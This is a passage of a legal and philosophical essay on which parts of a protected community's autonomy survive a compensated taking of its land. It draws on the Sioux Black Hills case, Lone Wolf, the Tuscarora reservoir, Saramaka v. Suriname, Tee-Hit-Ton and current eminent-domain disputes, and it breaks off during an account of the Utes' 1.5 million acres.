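# Compensated Takings and the Autonomy of Protected Communities

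## Takings, compensation and the parts of a community's autonomy

In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux Nation, a group of Native American peoples of the northern Great Plains, for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which Congress had taken in 1877. With a century of interest, the award came to more than $100 million. The Sioux tribes have never accepted the money, which the Interior Department invests on their behalf. Nauman (2025) reported in *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request* that the president of the Oglala Sioux, one of those tribes, still rules out selling the Hills for cash.

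People who turn down that much money presumably think they would lose something money cannot replace. As in their case, governments and companies have often taken or bought the land of a protected community, and they have often paid for it. A protected community is a group with a right to use and govern a territory that a stronger power has guaranteed in a treaty, statute or constitution. Which parts of its autonomy does the community keep after payment? The question matters to groups that hold such guarantees now, and it would come up again for a human enclave, a territory that a state reserved for humans to use and govern while AI systems ran most of the economy around it.

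### How land turns into money

A taking is a transfer of property to the state, or to a body the state empowers, without the owner's consent. Eminent domain is the state's legal power to take property for public use, and condemnation is the use of that power. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation for a taking. Courts normally measure it by fair market value, which is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. This measure excludes the owner's attachment to the place.

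In a voluntary sale, the owner can refuse and keep the land. In a buyout, most or all of a community's land is purchased by agreement, usually household by household, so every seller consents but the community may never vote as a body. In other cases, the state takes the land for little or no payment, and a court awards damages generations later. By then other people live there, and usually only the amount is still open to dispute.

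| | Who decides that the land changes hands | When the money comes | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | The state | Around the time of the taking | A court or official, from market value |
| Voluntary sale | Owner and buyer | At the sale | Owner and buyer |
| Buyout | Each household for itself | As each household signs | Buyer and household, usually starting from the buyer's offer |
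| Damages long afterwards | The state, in the past | Decades or generations later | A court, usually from the value at the time of the taking |

The prices can be far apart, as they were for the Black Hills. According to the 1980 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a federal commission tried in 1875 to buy the Hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The tribal leaders knew about the gold and wanted at least $70 million, so there was no sale. Congress took the Hills by statute two years later. A court eventually put their 1877 market value at $17.1 million before interest, nearly three times what the government had offered and about a quarter of what the Sioux had asked. Nobody knows what price a free negotiation would have reached, or whether it would have led to a sale.

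### Tribes, treaties and trust land

US law on these payments developed around Native American tribes and has its own vocabulary. Until 1871, the United States dealt with tribes by treaty. In a typical treaty, a tribe ceded land and either kept or moved to a reservation, which is an area set aside for it by a treaty, statute or other agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* (2025) reports 574 federally recognized tribes. Each has a government-to-government relationship with the United States, though some have no reservation and others have no land.

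Much tribal land is trust land, meaning the federal government holds the title for the benefit of a tribe or a tribal member. Nobody can sell or lease this land without the Interior Department's approval, and states and counties cannot tax it. With "restricted fee" land, the tribe or member holds the title but needs the same approval, while "fee" land is ordinary private property. The approval rule keeps land in tribal hands, but it can also delay a lease or an energy project that the tribe wants.

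Allotment was the policy of dividing reservations into individual plots. It was meant to force Indians to assimilate and to open the remaining land to settlers, according to Katsas (2026) in the federal appeals court opinion *Ute Indian Tribe v. United States*. Congress made it general policy in 1887 and ended it in 1934. Once a plot left trust status, states and counties could tax it, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs attributes the loss of thousands of acres to that change. Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90 percent between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*. Plots that stayed in trust passed to more heirs with each generation, so a single parcel can now have hundreds of owners.

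Congress can also override a treaty. In the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache that no cession of their common land would be valid unless three-fourths of the adult men signed. In 1900 Congress allotted the reservation anyway and opened about two million acres to settlers. The tribes said the 1892 agreement it relied on lacked the required signatures, and that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre when the text gave them $1. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to examine these claims. It held that Congress could pass laws that conflicted with Indian treaties and that courts had to presume Congress acted in good faith. In the Sioux case of 1980, the Court abandoned that presumption and told judges to examine the historical record when a tribe claims payment, but Congress kept its power to override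 treaties.

### Four parts of autonomy

A protected community's autonomy has four parts: the power to refuse the loss of its land, self-government over a place, a livelihood the group controls, and continuity as a group. Money would have to replace each of them in a different way.

The power to refuse is the ability to say no and keep the land. The Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 gave the Sioux a version of this power through the same three-fourths rule, which let just over a quarter of the adult men block any cession. In a household-by-household buyout, by contrast, a quarter of the owners can keep their own lots but cannot stop the others from selling. Owners can sell a veto, but only if they are free to turn down the offer. A court cannot supply that freedom by naming a price, because it sets the price only after the owner's refusal has been overridden. Lawyers call protection that includes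 a veto a property rule, and protection that allows a taking at an officially set price a liability rule.

Self-government over a place means making and enforcing rules for everyone there, through zoning, taxes, policing and courts. Money buys ownership without this authority, so a tribe that spends an award on a ranch outside its reservation does not gain the power to govern it. If the tribe wants the ranch to become trust land, it normally has to apply to the Interior Department, which has discretion to refuse. The Congressional Research Service notes that state and local governments sometimes oppose such applications because they stand to lose taxes and control over zoning. The federal energy laboratory NLR warns that private plots inside a reservation can also fragment jurisdiction and limit what a tribe may zone, tax or enforce. For money to replace self-government, some government would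 have to grant authority along with it.

Livelihood seems the easiest part of a community's autonomy to replace, since a fund can pay out as steadily as a herd or a mine, but the community may not control the payments. In August 1876 Congress cut off food for the Sioux unless they ceded the Black Hills and their outside hunting grounds. The act of 1877 then gave them rations on conditions they had no say over, and the Supreme Court later described these rations as an exchange for "their chosen way of life". The Ute bands of Colorado had a similar experience with cash. When they gave up their reservation in 1880, they kept a right to the proceeds of its sale, the kind of interest lawyers call compensable title. Under the 1880 act, as Katsas sets it out, the proceeds went first to reimburse the government for its costs and then to pay $1.25 an acre for any land the Utes received elsewhere.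 Only the remainder went into the Treasury for their benefit. A payment fully replaces a livelihood if it yields what the land yielded and the group itself decides how to invest and spend it.

Continuity is the hardest part to define. A group continues if children grow up as members, if people can tell who belongs, and if shared practices pass from one generation to the next. In Public Ethics Radio's *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (2013), the philosopher Anna Stilz describes "located life plans", the projects and relationships that people build around a particular place. Some of these could survive a move if everybody moved together, but others could not, such as the Taos Pueblo people's worship at Blue Lake or the Sioux's spiritual ties to the Black Hills.

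Money could help a group continue if a body that includes future members owned it and spent it on things that keep people together, such as schools. A per capita payment divides an award equally among individual members and leaves nothing for those not yet born. Pressure for such payments can build before the money is paid out. Nauman reported that when a journalist asked the Interior Department for the balance of the Black Hills account, the Oglala government objected, partly because the figure would help individuals press for immediate distributions.

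### Two invented villages

Suppose a village of 400 people has a treaty, and the state wants its valley. In the first version, the state moves everyone over the ridge to land of equal size and quality. The village keeps its council and courts and receives the same written guarantee as before, but nobody gets any money. In the second, each villager receives $5 million, and within a year they are living in thirty different cities.

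The village that moved over the ridge lost the power to refuse, at least on this occasion, and has reason to doubt the new guarantee. It still governs a place, works its own land and raises its children together. If it had a sacred spring in the valley, it also lost something that no equal land contains. That is a loss of continuity, and its seriousness depends on how much of the village's life involved the spring. In the version with the fortunes, the group loses self-government and any livelihood it controls, and continuity will probably last about as long as the people who remember the valley are alive.

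Now suppose the 400 rich villagers all agreed to sell. They had the power to refuse right up to the end and chose not to use it, and their community stopped existing. The other community survived without having agreed to anything. A rule that protects a community's consent will therefore not necessarily protect its survival, and vice versa.

The scattered villagers are also far better off in the ordinary sense. Their welfare, which covers income, health and safety, can rise while their community's autonomy falls. A community can also give up some welfare to protect its autonomy, as the Sioux tribes have by going without a great deal of money to keep a claim to land. US officials have repeatedly treated welfare and autonomy as the same thing. In the Sioux litigation, the government argued that it had acted as a guardian in the tribe's interest because it had spent at least $43 million on rations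 over three-quarters of a century. The courts rejected this argument, reasoning that the test was what Congress thought it was giving in 1877. A more basic problem is that feeding people shows concern for their welfare but is little evidence of whether they run their own affairs.

The second outcome is not necessarily bad, since each of the scattered villagers can do far more than before, which is a gain in personal autonomy. Someone who values communities only for what they do for their members could call the deal a success. Stilz's view is partly similar. She thinks the grandchildren of people expelled by a state usually lose the claim to return once they have flourishing lives elsewhere, though they may still have a claim to compensation. Her judgment is about what individuals are owed, and the old community may no longer exist even if those grandchildren flourish.

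### Two rival answers

One answer to the question of what survives is that payment changes the form of a community's wealth and leaves the community itself alone. The classic wording comes from *Lone Wolf*, where the U.S. Supreme Court called the 1900 act "a mere change in the form of investment". The idea is better than the case. Land is one asset among several, and trust land is an awkward one, since its beneficiaries need permission to lease it. A community with a large fund can hire lawyers, buy land that suits it better and see its children through college. Poor people may also simply want the money. Davies (2019), in *There’s more to the Black Hills Settlement than meets the eye*, a column by an Oglala Lakota writer, maintains that in 1980 all the Sioux tribes wanted to be paid and that one lawyer's injunction stopped it. (FindLaw's *Same Black Hills, More White Justice* has many Sioux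 politicians already turning against the money by then.)

The opposing answer is that payment ends the community. Jurisdiction attaches to land, so a community that loses its land loses its jurisdiction too. Cash is also much easier than a common pasture to divide into shares that members can take away. Payment often comes with extinguishment, the legal ending of a people's title, after which they can claim at most money. Many Sioux leaders reason this way. In 2026 all nine tribes in South Dakota backed work on a bill to return federal land in the Black Hills. NDN Collective's *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation* quotes a Cheyenne River Sioux elder repeating that the Hills are not for sale.

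The investment comparison is flawed whatever the price. If a guardian sells your farm and buys bonds with the proceeds, you may be as rich as before, but you did not make the decision. In *Lone Wolf*, Congress was the guardian, and the tribes had gone to court to stop the sale.

The history of the Utes fits neither answer well. The Supreme Court has described the end of tribal ownership of the reservation lands as the central feature of the 1880 act. The Ute tribe still exists, which is evidence against the view that payment on such terms ends a community. It has jurisdiction over the Uncompahgre Reservation in Utah, and in July 2026 it lost an appeal over 1.5 million acres there. But the tribe's survival is hard to attribute to the payment. The Uncompahgre band got that territory from an 1882 executive order, in which President Arthur set apart 1.9 million acres for it, and as Katsas notes,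 nothing in the 1880 act required him to do so.

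## The power to refuse and the right to be paid

Whether an owner can refuse to give up land depends less on the deed than on what others must do to get the land. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers their standard vocabulary for this. They separated the question of who has an entitlement, meaning anything the law lets a person keep or do, from the question of how others can get it.

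### One house under three rules

One of their examples is a house owned by a man called Taney, which his neighbor Marshall would like to buy. A property rule protects Taney, so Marshall has to offer a price that Taney accepts. Taney may ask for ten times the market price or refuse to sell. The state enforces his ownership without having to decide what the house is worth.

Then the government wants the house for a road. It can use eminent domain to take the house and pay what a court or official decides it is worth, even if Taney objects that he would have asked for much more. The house and the deed are the same as before, but eminent domain turns the property rule into a liability rule whenever the buyer is the state or a company to which the state has delegated the power.

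Finally, suppose Taney gets drunk and signs the house away. Courts will not enforce the sale, although both sides agreed to it. This is inalienability, a rule that forbids some or all transfers between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for such rules. A sale can hurt third parties, as when Taney sells to a polluter and his many neighbors cannot organize to pay him not to. People may want protection from their own moments of weakness, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Or the state may think it knows better than the owner. The approval rule for Indian trust land is a form of inalienability, but it does not by itself stop the government from taking the land.

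### Why a higher price does not help

With these terms, the main argument about payment and the power to refuse is short:

1. A community's autonomy includes the power to refuse the loss of the land it depends on.
2. A liability rule removes that power at any price, because whoever pays can take the land whether or not the community agrees.
3. So no payment under a liability rule preserves that part of the community's autonomy.

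The premise about liability rules is close to a definition, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to deny that autonomy includes a power to refuse, or accept the loss of autonomy and argue that it is sometimes worth it. The argument covers only one of the four parts of autonomy, and it does not show that every taking is wrong.

Suppose the valley of the same 400-person village has a market value of $20 million, and the state takes it for $200 million after all the villagers vote to refuse. Each villager receives $500,000 instead of $50,000, and if they pool the money they may be able to buy land together somewhere else. But their vote had no effect, and a larger payment would not have changed that.

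The villagers may have been bluffing and willing to sell for $300 million. If so, the state could have found out by bargaining longer. If the village would have agreed to a price the state was willing to pay, the taking saved only time and money; otherwise, it overrode the village's refusal.

A high price can also protect the village. Officials facing a $200 million bill may put their project elsewhere, and in practice this could save the valley more reliably than a veto that nobody enforces. But the protection disappears if a richer taker arrives or if somebody finds a billion dollars' worth of metal under the valley.

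### Ordinary landowners and public use

Every landowner in the United States is subject to eminent domain, and few people would call American homeowners unfree. If a liability rule is compatible with a homeowner's freedom, it may also be compatible with a community's autonomy.

Homeowners accept the rule only within limits. The Fifth Amendment allows takings for "public use", and in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the US Supreme Court held that economic development qualifies. According to Scharff (2007), in *A Common Tragedy*, the Connecticut city claimed 115 parcels covering 90 acres of waterfront. It planned private development around a Pfizer facility. According to Walayat (2026), in *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers*, the redevelopment never happened, Pfizer eventually left, and 45 states passed laws to reform eminent domain after a public backlash.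 The supreme courts of Michigan, Ohio and Oklahoma have also forbidden takings that transfer one private owner's property to another purely for economic development.

Many of the disputes in 2026 are about power lines. States let utilities condemn land, and utilities need new lines partly because AI data centers use so much electricity. Georgia Power is planning a 35-mile line that requires more than 300 parcels. CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* (2026) reports the company's estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the power will help serve data centers. *My childhood home is being taken* (Hong, 2026) reports that nearly 30 homes are in the way and that the company starts its offers at 125 percent of appraised value. Some owners can instead sell an easement, which lets the company run lines over land they keep. Georgia Power describes eminent domain as a last resort that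 accounts for less than 1 percent of its land transactions. It told Hong that it had used eminent domain five times in the past year and never on a home.

That is weak evidence that the other owners were happy to sell. Calabresi and Melamed point out that people settle accident claims before trial largely because a court would otherwise set the damages. A homeowner who knows the utility can go to court is presumably in a similar position. In eastern Pennsylvania, where the utility PPL is planning a 12-mile line, Fortune (2026) found landowners worried that PPL would condemn their land if they turned down its money. Nobody knows how many of these owners would refuse if the utility had to accept their refusal.

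Courts have ruled both ways on whether such lines are a public use. Walayat notes that the supreme courts of South Dakota and Vermont approved condemnations for lines that brought in-state customers at least some power and reliability. In 1984 Mississippi's supreme court rejected condemnation for a line into Louisiana that would have helped nobody in Mississippi. Walayat thinks lines that make the grid more reliable will probably count as a public use. Utilities argue that other customers can connect later. "This is built for everybody," an executive of the Wisconsin transmission company ATC said in E&E News' *Data center 'extension cord' draws landowners' ire*. Landowners answer that a line with one dominant customer is private. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that represents property owners, makes the same complaint about a Georgia rail line that it expects to serve only a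 few companies. A state appeals court has allowed condemnation for that line.

Even a strict public use test would not give owners a veto. A judge decides whether the purpose qualifies, and if it does, the owner has to give up the property.

The Georgia homeowners lose the power to refuse, but they keep most of what a protected community would lose with it. A family paid 125 percent of its home's appraised value can probably buy a house in the same county, under the same local government and near the same schools. Such families also have political representation. Voters helped push 45 state legislatures to act after *Kelo*. In Georgia, a woman whose mother's house was on the route said her congressman set up a meeting with Georgia Power, and the company later reported an agreement with the family.

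A protected community that loses its territory also loses its self-government. It usually has few votes in the body that takes the land, and sometimes none. Most Sioux, for example, were not US citizens when Congress took the Black Hills. Even if the community is paid 125 percent of the land's value, it can rarely buy another homeland, because few are for sale.

These replies work only for large losses, because the argument is about land that a community depends on. If the state takes a strip for a road along the edge of a big reservation, the community is in roughly the same position as the Georgia homeowners, and the objection is right.

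### Holdouts and the Tuscarora reservoir

Vetoes also let a few owners block something that would benefit many people. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with Guidacres, an imaginary tract of 1,000 parcels with 1,000 owners, which a town of 100,000 people wants for a park. The citizens would pay $100 each on average, or $10 million in all. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, so the park would create $2 million of value for the two sides to share. But every owner has a reason to hold out for a bigger share. If only 200 of them demand $20,000 and the rest accept $8,000, the total price is $10.4 million, which is more than the citizens would pay, and the park isn't created. Under a liability rule, the town pays each owner an officially set value and the park goes ahead.

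Calabresi and Melamed admit that the town cannot tell an owner who is holding out for a higher price from one who loves the place. When Taney insists that his land is worth $12,000 to him, though several neighbors have sold identical tracts for $10,000, he may be bluffing or sentimentally attached to it.

The deal at Guidacres fails because there are a thousand separate sellers. A community that owns its land in common and decides as one body is a single seller. It can still bluff, but the buyer has only one negotiation, and nobody gains by being the last to sign. Separate owners sometimes agree too. Scharff cites the communal apartments of the former Soviet Union, where each family could block the sale of the whole apartment. After the Soviet collapse, families reached agreements and sold anyway.

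Some communities do refuse, such as the Tuscarora Indian Nation in western New York. Its people had fled North Carolina after a war with colonists, and in 1804 they used the money from selling their old land to buy most of their New York reservation. In the 1950s the state's Power Authority planned a hydroelectric plant below Niagara Falls, at an estimated cost of $720 million, and wanted 1,383 acres of the reservation, or 22 percent, for its reservoir. In 1958 the Authority offered $1.5 million for the land, plus a community center and replacements for 37 houses, a package worth about $2.4 million in total. The tribe refused to sell and called the offer an empty gesture, because federal law barred the tribe from selling without Congress's consent.

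The Federal Power Commission, which licensed the plant, found that if the reservation land were refused, shrinking the reservoir to fit elsewhere would halve its storage and reduce dependable capacity by about 300,000 kilowatts, or about a sixth of the planned total. Using other land instead would cause long delays, high costs and severe disruption for the people living there. But the Commission also found that flooding the 1,383 acres would be inconsistent with the purpose of the reservation, and the Federal Power Act allowed a license on a reservation only if the Commission found that it would not be.

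In *Federal Power Commission v. Tuscarora Indian Nation* (1960), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the taking anyway. It held that the Act's safeguard covered only reservations on land in which the United States had a property interest, and the Tuscaroras owned theirs outright. A tribe with full title therefore had less protection than one whose land the government held in trust. The majority also decided that the statute against unapproved sales did not bind the United States or its licensees. If the statute did bind them, the tribe's consent would be necessary, and the land "could not be taken at all".

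The same 1,383 acres thus fell under all three of Calabresi and Melamed's rules. The tribe could refuse private buyers, it could not sell to them without federal approval, and a state agency with a federal license could take the land by paying for it.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Chief Justice Warren and Justice Douglas. He read the Act as protecting every tribal reservation, whoever held the title. He also relied on a 1794 treaty with the Six Nations, the confederacy to which the Tuscaroras belonged. The treaty left the land with its owners until they chose to sell. The majority replied that the treaty no longer covered this land because the Senecas had sold it in 1797. Black accepted that a reservoir elsewhere would cost more and displace more people, but wrote that "some things are worth more than money and the costs of a new enterprise."

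Even Black did not think the tribe could veto a decision by Congress. He saw no evidence that Congress had known about the Tuscarora land when it authorized the plant, and he wanted the Power Authority to go back to Congress and ask for the land openly. Congress could then have approved the taking within a day. This protection is modest, but it addresses the problem of representation, since legislators would at least have to know whose home they were taking. It might not have saved the land, since the government went ahead with the Kinzua Dam on Seneca land in the same period despite the same treaty.

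The Niagara figures suggest that a veto can be expensive without being ruinous, since New York would still have had a plant, though a smaller one or one with a costlier reservoir. The holdout objection is stronger where no other site exists and lives depend on the project, as they might with a flood barrier. The taking may well be justified then, but the community would still lose its power to refuse.

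### Dissenters inside the community

A community's veto binds its own members too. If 300 of the 400 villagers vote to stay, the other 100 cannot collect their half a million dollars each, and some of them may need it badly.

Every self-governing body overrules its minorities, however, and these 100 had a vote that could have won, whereas a state with eminent domain can take a village's land even if every resident objects. Individual sales can also be restricted for the reason Calabresi and Melamed give for inalienability, which is that a sale can harm people who are not party to it. Among the Saramaka, a people in the forests of Suriname whose ancestors escaped from slavery, each clan controls its own land but may not sell it out of the common territory. A Saramaka leader explained in an affidavit to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that the other clans could stop such a sale because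 it would affect the lives of all Saramaka.

Some groups bind themselves by the opposite method, deliberately creating the kind of divided ownership that arose unintentionally in Guidacres. According to Scharff, hiking clubs in Austria bought mountain land, split it into parcels too small to develop and gave these to their members, so that no future club leader could sell the mountain to a developer.

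The complaint still has force against a community that makes decisions badly. The Fort Laramie Treaty counted only the signatures of adult men, so women had no formal say over Sioux land. A veto held by a few chiefs or council members protects the community's land but may not reflect what most members want. It is also harder to defend if members who want to leave must do so with nothing.

### Consent as a legal standard

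International law has moved some way toward giving communities a veto. The usual phrase is "free, prior and informed consent", meaning that a community agrees without pressure, before the project starts and with accurate information. The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) applies this standard to relocation. Article 10 prohibits forcible removal and permits relocation only with such consent and after agreement on just and fair compensation. This is a property rule because compensation is required in addition to consent and cannot replace it.

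Under Article 28, a people whose land has been taken without its consent has a right to redress. This can mean getting the land back or, where that is impossible, fair compensation. Unless the people agrees to something else, the compensation should be land "equal in quality, size and legal status", money, or another appropriate remedy. The mention of legal status matters for self-government, because a ranch on ordinary private title would not qualify. But the article also accepts money, so a state could comply with it and still leave a people without a territory.

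For most other projects the Declaration is weaker. Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about whether a people can stop a project by withholding it.

The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, and no American court has to enforce it against Congress. The Assembly adopted it as "a standard of achievement" by 143 votes to 4. The United States voted against it and announced its support only in 2010.

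*Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007) has more legal weight. In the 1990s Suriname gave companies concessions to log and mine Saramaka territory without consulting the people who lived there, as ESCR-Net's *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* recounts. The Saramaka did not even have the protection of a liability rule, because the mining decree allowed compensation only for people with registered rights, which they lacked.

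The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the Saramaka but did not give them a general veto. Under the American Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict property rights if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary and proportionate, and serves a legitimate aim. When the property belongs to a tribal people, the restriction must also not deny their survival as a people. Before granting any concession, Suriname must therefore consult the Saramaka, guarantee them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have independent experts assess the impact. For a large project that would profoundly affect their rights to a large part of the territory, it must also obtain their free, prior and informed consent.

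This is roughly a liability rule for small intrusions and a property rule for large ones, which fits the reply about scale. But the court did not set an acreage or share of territory above which consent is required, so a government that expects a refusal has a reason to split its project into smaller ones.

The judgment binds Suriname and guides how the court reads the Convention in cases against other states that accept the court's jurisdiction. But a decade later, Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* reported that Suriname was neither seeking consent nor carrying out impact assessments. The United States has never ratified the Convention, so tribes there have to rely on federal law, under which even the right to be paid can depend on what kind of title they hold.

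## When United States law owes a tribe payment for land

A tribe that loses land to the United States may seem to have the same protection as any other owner, since the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for a taking. To collect the money, though, the tribe has to pass through five gates:

1. The United States must have recognized the tribe's title.
2. Congress must have consented to a lawsuit.
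3. A court must find that the government took the land and did not just manage it for the tribe.
4. The court must choose a date at which to value the land.
5. The court must decide whether the government also owes interest.

Congress directly controls recognition and consent. Federal judges decide the other questions, but largely based on what Congress did and when.

### Land that Congress never recognized

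In 1951 the Secretary of Agriculture sold a private company all the merchantable timber on a stretch of the Alaskan coast. The Tee-Hit-Tons, a Tlingit clan of about 65 people, claimed more than 350,000 acres there, where they fished for salmon, hunted and had villages. They sued for compensation, but in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require the government to pay them.

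If Congress has declared, by treaty or other agreement, that a tribe will hold land permanently, the tribe has recognized title and the government must pay if it takes the land. A tribe that has only lived on the land, for however long, has aboriginal title, which the Supreme Court described as "permission from the whites to occupy." The government protects such a tribe against other intruders but can end the occupancy itself without paying.

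The Court based this rule on conquest. The Tee-Hit-Tons answered that Russia, which held Alaska until 1867, had never seized their land and that they had their own idea of ownership. Their chief testified that any member could use any part of the territory, and that the part he used was his until he stopped using it. The Court thought this resembled the land use of nomadic tribes and was "more a claim of sovereignty than of ownership." So the clan's communal control of its territory, which is close to self-government over a place, counted against its claim for payment.

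In 1909 the Court had upheld a Philippine farmer's claim to 370 acres that neither Spain nor the United States had recognized. In *Tee-Hit-Ton* it distinguished that claim, to a farm one family had fenced and worked for three generations, from a communal claim to a vast uncultivated area. It also said the United States had acquired the Philippines to administer them for their inhabitants, whereas "the dominant purpose of the whites in America was to occupy the land."

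Three justices dissented without attacking the rule. Justice William O. Douglas argued that Congress had recognized the land in an 1884 statute, which said Alaska's Indians "shall not be disturbed in the possession" of lands they used or claimed. The majority thought the statute only preserved the existing situation until Congress decided what to do. Douglas's reading fits the congressional debates better, since a senator had the words "or now claimed by them" added so that the Indians would keep more than the land they physically occupied.

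Cost clearly influenced the majority. In an earlier case about a band of Tillamook Indians, the land was worth $3 million and the interest came to $14 million. The government had warned that similar pending claims would total $9 billion with interest. The Court concluded that the only workable course was for Congress to make voluntary contributions for Indian lands, with no obligation to pay their value with interest.

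### Permission to sue

Nobody can sue the United States for money without its consent, and recognized title is of little use to a tribe that cannot sue. Before 1946, Congress had no general procedure for tribal treaty claims, so each tribe had to lobby for its own statute allowing it to sue.

Congress passed a statute in 1920 that let the Sioux sue, and they did so in 1923, according to the history reproduced on FindLaw. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, dismissed the case in 1942, ruling that the statute did not let it consider whether the Sioux had received an adequate price. They tried again before the new Indian Claims Commission, lost in 1954, had the case reopened because of their former lawyer's failings, and won in 1974. The following year the Court of Claims wrote of a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings," but ruled that its 1942 judgment,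 right or wrong, barred the Sioux from claiming a taking. Only Congress could lift that bar, which it did in 1978.

Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter when the Supreme Court decided the case in 1980, thought Congress had no power to pass the 1978 statute because it set aside a final judgment and ordered a new trial, which only courts may do. The majority answered that Congress had waived a defense, as any debtor can, and had left the outcome to the judges. Rehnquist pointed out that Congress could have voted to pay the interest instead. The Sioux's lawyer had told the justices that he could not persuade Congress "to go that far."

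Rehnquist's rule would have left the Sioux with damages but no interest. The majority's rule gave them interest too, but they still needed permission to sue from the government that had taken their land. That requirement matters less for a taking today, because an existing statute, the one the Tee-Hit-Tons used, lets tribes sue over losses since 1946.

### Guardian or taker

Once in court, a tribe has to show that the government took its land. This is hard because the government claims to be the tribe's guardian, and a guardian may sell a ward's property.

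In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache argued that the three-fourths clause in their treaty gave them an interest in the land protected by the Fifth Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this would leave Congress powerless in an emergency if the Indians refused to agree. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, called the sale a change of investment, and told the tribes to take any complaint to Congress. The tribes did receive 320 acres for each head of family, 480,000 acres of common grazing land, and $2 million for the rest.

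The Court ruled the other way in two cases about the Shoshone of Wyoming. In 1878 the government had settled the Northern Arapaho on the Shoshone reservation. In *Shoshone Tribe v. United States* (1937), Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the power to manage a tribe's land did not include giving it to others without paying. The government then argued that the Shoshone had only a right to live on the land, so the payment should not cover its timber and minerals. In 1938 the Court rejected that argument and included both in the payment. Leaving them out would have let the government take what might be the most valuable part of a reservation without paying for it.

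These two lines of cases were hard to reconcile. In 1968 the Court of Claims tried to do it in a case about the Fort Berthold Reservation, and in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court approved its test:

- If Congress made "a good faith effort to give the Indians the full value of the land," it acted as a trustee and only changed the property from land into money. There was no taking, and the Just Compensation Clause does not apply.
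- If Congress made no such effort, it used its power of eminent domain. It took the land and owes just compensation.

Judges have to apply this test to objective evidence, such as statutes, committee reports and what officials told Congress at the time. They must also ask whether the payment was adequate, and they cannot simply take the government's word that it acted in good faith. But a trustee who honestly tried to pay a fair equivalent is not at fault if the price later looks somewhat low.

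The 1877 act failed the test. The only possible payment the Sioux received was food rations. Neither the commissioners who dealt with them nor anyone in Congress had called the rations a fair equivalent for the Black Hills, and the government did not dispute this. The rations also depended on children attending school and on adults working wherever the land suited farming.

Rehnquist also disagreed about the facts. He preferred the 1942 court's account, in which Congress could not keep the miners out, feared serious conflict, and exchanged the Hills for rations and 900,000 acres of grazing land because it thought this best for both sides. He accused the majority of relying on "revisionist" historians. The majority replied that he had not named any historian who shared his view, and that the 1942 court had reached its account largely by presuming good faith. The majority had the stronger case.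 The 1877 act mentioned the grazing land only where it redrew the reservation's borders, not where it set out what the Sioux would get for the Hills. The government had not argued in the Court of Claims that this land was a significant part of the payment, although it relied on it somewhat before the Supreme Court.

### Why the test assumes that money can replace land

A judge applying this test has to assume that land and money are interchangeable. Paying full value is a "mere substitution of assets," as the Court of Claims put it, only if the exchange destroys nothing the trustee was supposed to protect.

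For many trusts, it is reasonable to assume that a sale at a fair price serves the beneficiary, as when a trustee sells a child's railroad shares and buys government bonds. But if a trustee holds a house with instructions to let a family live in it forever, selling it would defeat the purpose of the trust, even at an excellent price. The land in the Fort Laramie Treaty is more like the house, because the treaty set it apart for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation." Yet the judge only has to ask whether Congress tried to pay what the land was worth.

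The Court's defenders can fairly say that the Sioux asked only for money in this suit and conceded that Congress had the power to break the treaty, and that a court that can only award money has to put a price on whatever the plaintiff lost. This explains why the award was money, but it doesn't explain the rule for trustees. Under that rule, there is no taking when Congress, in good faith, pays a tribe full value for its land, so a tribe that gets a fair price for land it refused to sell has no constitutional claim left. When a state forces a homeowner to sell, lawyers still call it a taking even if the state pays full value.

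### The date and the interest

For a taking, the government owes the tribe the land's value on the day it was taken, plus enough to make up for paying late. The Black Hills were taken on February 28, 1877, so the tribe was not owed any later rise in their value.

The date also affected compensation for the gold. In November 1875, President Grant confidentially decided that the Army would stop resisting the miners. By the time of the 1877 act, trespassing prospectors had removed gold worth $450,000 in the ground. The Claims Commission counted its removal as part of the taking, but the Court of Claims did not, so the gold earned no interest.

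The last years of the Sioux case were about interest. The United States does not owe interest on claims against it unless a statute requires it or the claim is for a taking under the Fifth Amendment. The government had stopped contesting its liability for $17.5 million in damages for dishonorable dealing, which carried no interest. If the 1877 act was a taking, the Sioux would also get 5 percent a year on $17.1 million, which is $855,000 a year, or about $88 million by 1980. The Tillamooks lost their $14 million in interest in 1951, when the Supreme Court decided that they were recovering under a statute and not under the Constitution.

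The $88 million is modest for a delay of 103 years because it is simple interest. At 5 percent compounded annually, $17.1 million would have grown to about $2.6 billion by 1980. That figure overstates what the Sioux lost, since they would presumably have spent some of the money, but simple interest understates it unless they would never have reinvested any of the income.

### The Utes' 1.5 million acres

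The right to be paid can also decide whether a tribe gets land back. President Arthur set apart 1.9 million acres for the Uncompahgre Utes in 1882. The government allotted about 12,500 of those acres to individuals, sold some 400,000, and still administers the remaining 1.5 million. In 2016 the Ute tribe asked the Interior Department to return that remaining land under the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, which lets the Secretary restore the "remaining surplus lands" of a reservation that the government had opened to sale.

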